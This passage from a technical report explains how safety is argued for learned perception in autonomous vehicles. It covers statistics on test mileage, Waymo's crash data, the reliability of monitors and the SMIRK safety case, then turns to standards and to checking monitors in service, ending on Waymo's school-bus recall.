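| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
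| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row comes from the rule of three, which gives $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot use test driving alone to show, before release, that their cars cause few enough deaths and injuries. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, compared with the 1.09 used here.

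### What Waymo's mileage can show

The obvious reply to RAND is to use a bigger fleet. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). In September 2026 the company put the total at 271 million, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). RAND's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than four years to drive those additional 100 million or so miles.

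*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles, which is a lot of evidence about injuries. The study divides crashes into 11 types and takes its human benchmarks from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). According to more recent Waymo figures, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026.

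Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies have to report even minor bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. To make the comparison fairer, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes of highly automated vehicles. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

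That is about 64 Waymo crashes. If the human rate is exact and the crashes are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the result also depends on the judgements about who would have called the police. Streetsblog (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain the gap. Insurance claims avoid this problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the general driving population.

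At the human death rate in RAND's table, the expected number of deaths over 56.7 million miles is about 0.6, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a better than even chance of recording none. Over 271 million miles the expected number is about three, so that distance is almost enough to satisfy the rule of three if nobody has died. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. RAND's benchmark counts every death regardless of blame, so a fair comparison would have to include a crash in which a speeding driver hit a stationary robotaxi.

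Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a figure for serious crashes, an outcome closer to death. Serious crashes are more common than fatal ones, so their rate can be estimated more reliably, but applying the result to deaths assumes that deaths fall by a similar proportion. RAND's benchmark is a national average that includes fast rural roads, and the right benchmark for city taxis is probably lower and so harder to beat. Waymo has changed its software repeatedly, sometimes through recalls, so not all of the 271 million miles were driven on the current version.

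Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The record is consistent with RAND's main conclusion, which was about evidence available before release, because Waymo collected most of these miles while carrying the public. Crash rates for a whole car also don't show how much its monitors contributed.

### Multiplying two smaller claims

A monitor seems to offer a way round the 30 million hours. In the motorway example, the perception software misses a hidden vehicle once in 100,000 hours. If the monitor misses 1% of those failures and the fallback always works, the rate of unhandled failures is

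$$\lambda_{\text{car}} = \lambda_{\text{component}} \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{component fails}),$$

or one in 10 million hours. The developers could then try to prove each half separately. The component's half needs only 300,000 hours without a failure, which 1,000 cars can drive in less than two weeks.

The monitor's half is much harder. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of failures, it catches $n$ in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$. For a miss rate of 1%, this first drops below 5% at 299:

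$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

The developers need 299 real failures of the component, and the monitor has to catch them all. At one failure in 100,000 hours, collecting them takes about 30 million hours of operation, so splitting the claim hasn't reduced the operating time needed. If the developers make the component ten times more reliable, it takes 300 million hours. The earlier requirement of 99.5% coverage would need 598 failures. Conformal guarantees limit false alarms but don't limit misses, so they can't replace any of these failures.

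Injected faults are much quicker to collect, but the miss rate in the formula applies to the component's real failures. Suppose haze makes up 1% of driving hours but causes half of the component's failures, and the monitor misses 50% of failures in haze and 0.5% in clear air. If the team spreads its injected faults evenly over driving hours, it will measure a miss rate of about 1%, which implies an unhandled failure every 10 million hours. But the monitor misses about 25% of the component's real failures, so the car has an unhandled failure about every 400,000 hours.

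### Failures with a shared cause

In this example, haze affects both the component and its monitor. Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared causes by having separate teams build the parts. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them. If failures were independent, two such versions would fail together on about one input in two million. Butler and Finelli report that joint failures were far more common than independence predicted, and that Knight and Leveson could reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

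One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones. Learned components have more ways to share a weakness, such as a shared camera or gaps in shared training images. In the Tesla crashes described earlier, the monitor failed when the perception software did.

Engineers also cannot prove that parts fail independently by running them together for a while. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose a shared cause makes them fail together once in 10 million hours instead. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Anyone who took that result as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

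### A better driver with a less useful monitor

The monitor's miss rate can also change when the monitor itself stays the same. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions as it learned. A separate monitor, which contained no machine learning, used lidar to track objects ahead and braked if the car came too close.

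The team tested each version on the same 2,400 trips (150 routes, each at four levels of traffic with four random variations). They recorded each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed it with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds before any crash, to see whether it would have prevented that crash. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

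| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

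In the heavier traffic, the later version crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. It had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could handle, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor couldn't correct. A developer who measured coverage on version 2 and assumed it still held for version 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39% across the traffic levels.

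Terrosi and colleagues call it "illusory" to multiply separate estimates for the driver and the monitor. They conclude that developers have to assess the two together after every change to the learned part. The 299 failures collected on an old version would then not be valid evidence for a new one.

The experiment used a very bad driver, which crashed every few kilometres even after training, so that the team could count plenty of crashes. They don't expect the numbers to apply to real cars. They also set up the replays so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. The experiment does show that the effect can happen, so a safety argument can't assume that it won't.

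### A monitor with no faults at all

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to multiply that doesn't require the component and the monitor to fail independently. It suits a monitor so simple that it may contain no dangerous fault. Instead of estimating how often the monitor misses, the assessor estimates the probability $q$ that it has any such fault. A monitor without one catches every failure it is responsible for. For a monitor with one, the assessor assumes the worst, that it misses them all. The expected rate of unhandled failures is then at most

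$$\lambda_{\text{component}} \times q.$$

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because a fault in the monitor's design is either present or absent whatever the weather, so haze can't cause it at the same time as a perception failure. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the true chance of failure, which nobody is likely to know, from the assessor's estimate of it, and notes that the estimate needs only simple arithmetic. If the component fails once in 100,000 hours and the assessor is 99% sure that the monitor is faultless, the estimate is one unhandled failure in 10 million hours. Mathematical proof and close inspection of a small program could justify that 99% confidence without needing 299 real failures.

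The result is an average over two possibilities. Every car in the fleet has the same monitor, so there is a 99% chance that no car ever has an unhandled failure and a 1% chance that each has one every 100,000 hours. In the second case, a fleet of 1,000 cars running continuously would have one about every four days. The assessor's opinions of the two parts may also be wrong for the same reason, for example if the assessor based both on a hazard analysis that left out haze.

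The larger difficulty is finding a monitor that could be faultless. It isn't credible to claim that a neural network monitor is faultless. Even for a simpler monitor, a proof about the program doesn't cover obstacles that the sensors miss, as with the simple controllers described earlier. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor was simple and had no learned parts, yet it missed between 24% and 46% of the crashes it was supposed to prevent.

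### Adding what was known beforehand

The rule of three leaves out everything the developers learned before the test. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updating those probabilities as evidence arrives. But when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify one in full detail.

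In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only a few beliefs and works out the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to RAND's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their assessor wants 95% confidence that a car's death rate $p$ is no higher than the human rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. Before the road test, the assessor is 90% sure that the developers have met a goal $\epsilon$ of one hundredth of that rate, perhaps because the car has a simple safety system that engineers have verified.

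A prior that puts 90% on "the rate is exactly $\epsilon$" and 10% on "the rate is just above $p$" gives the most sceptical conclusion. A car only slightly worse than the limit is the hardest kind of unsafe car to expose by driving. If $\theta$ is the assessor's initial confidence in the goal, then after $n$ miles without a death the confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-p n}}.$$

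Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p - \epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

The required distance is 476 million miles when $\theta = 0.1$, 69 million when $\theta = 0.9$ (a quarter of RAND's 275 million), and zero when $\theta = 0.95$.

In that last case, the assessor must already be 90% confident before the test, and the 69 million miles only raise that confidence to 95%. Being 90% sure that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief, and engineers would need good evidence for it from verification and the records of similar systems. The method also assumes that the death rate is the same for every mile, that the miles are independent, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change.

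A single death can undo most of the advantage. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, the same assessor would need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian analysis that starts with every rate equally likely. The assessor believes that a car that has met its goal could be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car has not met its goal.

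An assessor can also use the method to carry some evidence over from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe the new version meets the strict goal.

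Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend the method to a monitor that decides whether to let a driving system continue or to intervene. An assessor who knows whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm may reach a much harsher conclusion than one who doesn't. If the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor might never miss, a single miss reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later success restores it. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but in one example this takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions. An assessor whose records don't give the type of failure would calculate about a thousandth of that number. Developers who want to use this kind of evidence therefore need to log misses and false alarms separately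 from the start.

Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has some doubt about this assumption, a growing record of correct decisions at first raises the guaranteed confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without failures can come from a long stretch of easy conditions as well as from a reliable monitor.

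## Writing and judging the safety case

Test driving can't prove a very low accident rate before release, so a safety case has to include other evidence, such as records of how the developers chose the training data, tests by independent engineers and an analysis of what the machine does after an alarm. Someone who doubts the machine is safe enough should be able to trace the argument down to individual test results and find any faulty step.

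### From a hazard to a working detector

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, and each ends with a template for one part of the safety argument. Engineers draw the argument as a diagram, with lines from each claim to the narrower claims or evidence that support it.

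The fullest public example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and safety argument with *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and warn that nobody should use it in a real car. When radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then acts as a monitor and prevents the car from braking if the detected object looks too unlike the training images. This is meant to avoid "ghost braking", emergency braking for something that isn't a person.

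| AMLAS stage | What the developers must produce | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements that the whole system places on the component | Required braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the component | Set limits such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, in three separate sets | Simulated eight human figures and five plain shapes, and put each in only one set |
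| 4. Training | A model, with reasons for the main design choices | Trained the network and the autoencoder, and set their thresholds |
| 5. Verification | Tests on unused data by people who did not build the model | Had engineers from another company test it on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, a log of expected errors, and a case for the monitoring and the response to alarms | Ran 38 basic scenarios, and logged that the autoencoder was unreliable at close range |

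Engineers may go through the stages several times, since a failed test can send them back to collect more data or change a requirement. The translation in the second stage can go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues point out that it is less dangerous for a network to read a 40 mph sign as 30 mph than as 70 mph. A plain accuracy target would count the two mistakes equally.

### A short argument for a pedestrian detector

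In condensed form, the argument for SMIRK's detector and monitor runs as follows.

1. The learned component meets its safety requirements on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Claims 2 to 7 support this one.
2. The requirements are the right ones. A hazard workshop identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and ghost braking, and engineers from several organisations inspected the resulting document.
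3. The data represent the road. They come from 4,928 simulated scenes with people, at varied speeds, angles and distances, and 100 scenes with plain shapes.
4. The component finds pedestrians. With the monitor on, it missed them in 3.2% of images within 50 m, and the limit is 7%.
5. The monitor prevents ghost braking. Within 80 m it cut false detections from 330 to 23, or 0.015% of images, and the limit is 0.1%.
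6. The complete system works. The car braked in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with a shape.
7. The response to an alarm is safe. The car doesn't brake, and the driver stays in control.

### Where the argument is weakest

Claims 4 and 5 both pass, but the monitor that makes claim 5 true weakens claim 4. Within 80 m, it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972, adding nine misses for every false detection it removed.

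Nearly all of the extra misses, 2,546 out of 2,762, involved an adult man. The only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker, while the three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The monitor probably rejected the worker because he looked unlike the figures in the training data. All the extra misses were within 50 m. If the images at that range divide evenly among the three figures in the verification data, the component missed the worker in 8% to 9% of his images, which is over the 7% limit. The average miss rate was only 3.2% because the component rarely missed the woman or the child.

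Borg and colleagues checked only children separately, because they considered them the most troublesome group. The component missed children in only 0.81% of images within 50 m. With the monitor on, the worker was a harder case than the children.

The system tests offer some reassurance, because the car braked for the worker in all four basic scenarios that included him. But the team tested only 25 of the 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios. Also, once the monitor rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so a single bad image before braking starts could prevent the car from making an emergency stop for a pedestrian.

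The limits themselves can be challenged. Borg and colleagues required 93% accuracy within 80 m, a figure they took from an illustrative example in AMLAS and then checked in their own simulations. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries, whereas the developers of the motorway car derived their monitor's 99.5% that way. Another requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. The verification result with the monitor on was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit. Borg and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two limits, which may be a mistake.

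Claim 3 depends on what the team put in the simulator. The monitor learned from pictures of people and then had to reject cubes and pyramids. Real roads have deer, traffic cones and blowing plastic bags, and rejecting simple shapes is weak evidence that the monitor would reject any of these. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data severely limit the variety of such examples.

Claim 7 relies on the driver. The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. SMIRK starts checking only when a collision is less than four seconds away, so a driver who needs four seconds to take over would be too late. AMLAS doesn't settle whether the driver can take over in time, because it assumes the requirements given to the component are correct and leaves proving this to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

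### Using out-of-distribution detection at every stage

A monitor usually first appears in the safety argument at the deployment stage. In their 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues show how methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can help throughout development.

When engineers write the specification, they can set measurable targets for the detector and decide what follows an alarm, as for any other monitor.

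During data collection, generative models can create examples near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) that would be expensive or impossible to collect. Other methods find images with wrong labels. The review cites a comparison of 20 detection methods in which unreliable labels clearly reduced performance, by amounts that were hard to predict.

During training and verification, a detector can reveal parts of the ODD where the network is uncertain. Developers can then collect more data there or narrow the ODD. The criteria for release can include how often and how accurately the detector flags OOD inputs. In service, the detector can check for single odd inputs, gradual shifts and entirely new situations.

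Using the same detector to find gaps in the training data and to monitor the machine in operation is a risk. If the detector can't recognise a certain kind of situation as missing from the training data, it will leave that gap unfilled and then fail to raise an alarm when the machine meets such a situation. The evidence from the two stages would then agree only because both share the same weakness.

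Hodge and colleagues add several warnings for anyone who cites a detector in a safety case:

- **Metrics.** Some researchers treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety. There is no standard set of measures for judging these detectors in autonomous systems, and outside image analysis there are few agreed baselines.
- **Run time.** Very few papers report how long a detector takes, and even fewer consider the worst case. SMIRK had to process ten images a second, which allows 100 milliseconds each. The median was 22.0 milliseconds and the longest was 51.6, but the longest time in a test is not a guaranteed maximum.
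- **Task relevance.** A ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones. A detector that considers the whole image may raise an alarm anyway.
- **Intended and specified behaviour.** Engineers can rarely write down everything they want a system to do. The gap makes unexpected inputs more likely in service.

SMIRK illustrates the last warning. Its developers intended the monitor to stop the car from braking for things that aren't people. They specified that it should reject false detections that don't resemble the training data, but the monitor they built tests only for resemblance. A construction worker doesn't resemble the training data, so the monitor could work as built and still reject a correct detection of a person, which the developers didn't intend.

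### A learned monitor needs assurance of its own

SMIRK's monitor is itself a neural network, so it is open to the same questions as the detector. The developers found several faults in it. When they gave it the whole image, the background masked the differences between people and shapes, so they gave it only the area around the detected object. It still couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for anything within 10 m.

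Adding a second learned monitor to watch the first would only raise the same questions. Hodge and colleagues note that if the operating environment changes after release, developers may have to retrain both the network and its detector and update the safety case.

One option is to end the chain with a component simple enough to verify. SMIRK has a small set of rules that reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. A verified fallback controller, as in the ASTM standard for drones, serves the same purpose on a larger scale. Like the rule-based monitors described earlier, these components handle only the cases that someone anticipated.

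Developers can also treat the detector and monitor as one component and test only their combined output. Most of SMIRK's numerical requirements apply to this combined output. But a weak monitor can pass such a test. SMIRK's monitor had to remove only 52% of the detector's 330 false detections to meet the limit of 0.1% of images, so the requirements would not have exposed a monitor that let nearly half of the false detections through.

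A more cautious option is to argue that the machine is safe enough without the monitor, and to count whatever the monitor catches as extra protection. The main claim then doesn't depend on the monitor's coverage, though false alarms still matter. This option isn't available for a machine that needs a monitor because its perception isn't good enough.

### What rules and standards require

In official documents, "monitoring" can mean either software on the machine that checks the machine's inputs and outputs, or a manufacturer's duty to track its products after sale. A document that requires tracking after sale doesn't necessarily require monitoring software on the machine.

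For cars, the older standard ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, which is how learned perception often fails. Borg and colleagues, working from a 2022 draft, describe a process in which developers test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and change the design until the remaining risk is small enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case of a whole autonomous product.

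The newest rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Its number is 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and they must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

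In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that both sets of draft UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft technical regulation sets no single performance figure. The draft required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences and to fit vehicles with data recorders, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the adopted rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

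Aviation is further behind. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on machine learning covers applications that assist people or work with them, but not machines that act without a person. EASA has also published the final report of a two-year research project it commissioned to identify concrete ways for applicants to comply.

EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the main aviation standard in preparation, which is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their joint committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the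 target date for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, a common way to train policies that choose a machine's actions.

| Document | Status | Main demand related to monitoring | Number or argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and watch for new hazards in service | Argument, with risk targets that the developer chooses |
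| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Justify the safety of the AI component, and keep checking it in operation | Argument |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Track indicators that show whether the safety case still holds | Argument, with indicators that the developer chooses |
| EASA guidance, Issue 2 | Published in 2024, not binding | Monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within specified limits | Argument, with limits that the applicant chooses |
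| ED-324/ARP6983 | Under development in June 2026 | Not final | Evidence that developers followed a set process |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted in June 2026 | Monitor vehicles in service and report serious occurrences | Argument, backed by audits |

None of the published documents sets a minimum coverage for a monitor, so developers who want a number must derive one from the hazard and defend it. This is sensible, since a lawnmower and an air taxi shouldn't have the same target, but it also lets a developer choose a target that its product already meets, unless the assessor objects.

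### Critics and defenders of safety cases

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger but had become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

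Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases on similar grounds in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they would do better to look for ways it is unsafe. SMIRK shows how this can happen even in an open and careful project. Its team tested it on hundreds of thousands of images and reported that every requirement passed, although the team's own tables contained the evidence about the construction worker.

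Independent verification helps catch omissions in a safety case, and defenders of current practice point out that AMLAS already requires people other than the developers to verify the model. But SMIRK's independent testers tested against the list of requirements and groups in the project's plan. A reviewer who is free to choose new questions, such as which person the monitor rejects most often, has a better chance of finding an omission.

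Another safeguard is to write down doubts. AMLAS requires developers to log the errors they expect the component to make. It also marks points in the diagram where they must separately justify confidence in the data and the training process. SMIRK's log lists the network's worse performance on partly hidden pedestrians and distant children, but it doesn't include the worker.

Developers can also state how confident they are in each claim. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the six supporting claims for SMIRK. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six claims hold is

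$$0.95^6 \approx 74\%.$$

Depending on how the doubts are related, the true figure could be from 70% to 95%. The exercise is useful because it shows how small doubts add up, but the inputs are opinions. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in this way. They found that the methods could give implausible results and advised against relying on them without more validation.

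There is also little direct evidence that following such guidance makes machines safer. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, doesn't consider its assurance objectives for autonomous systems "proven through use", although several projects had applied them before it published them.

The strongest defence of writing a safety case may be that it gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. They can see the problem with the construction worker only because Borg and colleagues published results for separate groups, with and without the monitor. A company that released only the overall miss rate of 3.2% would have appeared to meet its limit comfortably.

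## Checking in service that failures are being caught

A monitor's alarm log records the failures the monitor caught and its false alarms, but not the failures it missed. A fleet operator has to discover those some other way, usually hours or weeks later.

### Finding failures that no monitor flagged

Interventions are the easiest place to start. Whenever a safety driver brakes or a remote worker overrules the car, software can check whether the monitor raised an alarm in the seconds before. If it didn't, and the intervention was necessary, the monitor missed a failure. A person has to watch the recording to judge whether the intervention was necessary, because drivers also take over out of caution. Operators look for near misses in a similar way, by searching the logs for hard braking or moments when the car was less than a second from a collision.

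Later sensor data can reveal failures that did no harm. A car approaching a stopped lorry gets a much better view of it at 30 m than at 80 m. After the trip, software can trace the lorry backwards through the recording and mark each earlier frame in which the cameras should have shown it. If the perception network reported a clear road in those frames and the monitor raised no alarm, the monitor missed a failure, even though the car stopped comfortably. The method finds only objects that the sensors eventually detected, so it would miss a cable that a drone flew just past without ever detecting.

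Passengers, police officers and road workers sometimes notice failures that the vehicle recorded as normal driving. They can complain only if they saw the failure and knew whom to tell, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that failures are being caught.

Operators can also review a random sample of uneventful trips. By the rule of three, reviewing 3,000 trips without finding a missed failure shows only that such failures affect fewer than about one trip in 1,000. Dangerous failures are usually rarer than that, so reviewers should spend much of their time on trips likely to contain hazards, such as those that pass schools at eight in the morning.

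Two methods together can give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists count fish this way. If one method finds $n_1$ failures, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ failures appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose an operator's log search finds 30 cases of a car passing a stopped school bus, cameras on the buses find 20, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The two lists contain 38 different cases, so both methods missed about 12. The formula assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. If both tend to miss the same ones, for instance in heavy rain, the true total is higher.

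### Drift tests and late labels

Most of these methods need a person to decide what really happened. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 academic studies and 36 documents such as blogs and white papers, reports that correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers therefore watch for drift, a change in the system's inputs or predictions, as a substitute for measuring errors. Some of this work is manual, such as inspecting the system periodically or relying on user feedback. The review found far more mature tools for tracking performance and drift than for checking responsible use, but few that are automated and easy to customise. It also found that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face.

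The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to detect drift in one quantity, such as image brightness. It compares a reference sample with a recent one. For every value $x$, it calculates the share of each sample at or below $x$, and it reports the largest gap:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{reference}}(x) - F_{\text{recent}}(x) \right|.$$

If each sample has $n$ independent readings and nothing has changed, $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.06 for 1,000 readings and 0.002 for a million. With a million readings, a shift of 0.005 standard deviations in average brightness reaches the limit, so pooled data from a large fleet will fail the test almost every week for harmless reasons. A better limit comes from experiments that measure how large a shift the network can tolerate.

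Pooling can also hide a serious change. If one frame in 1,000 shows a school bus, even a complete change in how school buses look can move $D$ by at most 0.001. Operators therefore need to run the test separately for each city, time of day and type of scene.

A control chart tracks a count over time and raises an alarm when the count leaves its usual range. For rare events with an average of $\mu$ per week, the usual upper limit is

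$$\mu + 3\sqrt{\mu}.$$

Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and averages three near misses per million miles, or six a week. The chart's limit is then 13.3. If a software update doubles the rate, the chance of at least 14 near misses in a given week is about 32%, so the chart takes an average of about three weeks to raise an alarm. If the rate stayed the same, the chart would give a false alarm about once in five years.

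An operator has to choose carefully what to chart. In the school-bus failures described below, a drift test on camera images would have found nothing, because the change was in Waymo's software rather than in the buses. A chart of how often the cars passed stopped buses could have shown the problem. That chart requires someone to check whether each bus had its lights flashing, and the count is incomplete until they finish.

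### Giving each assumption a limit

A safety performance indicator connects a measurement like this to the safety case by setting a limit beyond which a particular claim in the case no longer holds. In a dynamic safety case, as Buysse and colleagues described it in 2025, each assumption has a measurement and a limit that triggers action. The operator revises the argument as evidence arrives from service, instead of waiting for an accident or the next scheduled review.

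An indicator for school buses might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its red lights and folds away its stop arm |
| Assumption | Neither the driving software nor a remote worker sends the car past a bus with active signals |
| Measurement | The number of passes in the last 5,000 encounters |
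| Counting encounters | Separate software searches the recordings of every trip for school buses |
| Outside check | Staff compare the results with school districts' camera records every month |
| Labelling time | Staff review each possible pass within two days |
| First limit | After one pass, engineers find the cause within a week |
| Second limit | After six passes, the fleet avoids school routes at pick-up and drop-off times until a fix has passed its tests |

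The second limit allows for chance variation. If cars pass one active bus in 2,000, which this operator considers tolerable for a short time, there is about a 4% chance of six or more passes in 5,000 encounters. If they pass one in 500, the chance is 93%.

The outside check tests the indicator itself. If a district's cameras recorded a pass that the log search missed, the operator would have to repair the search before trusting its count again.

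### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, Waymo explains that a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the robotaxi drove on while children might still be crossing. A monitor that checked only whether the robotaxi had detected the bus would have missed this fault.

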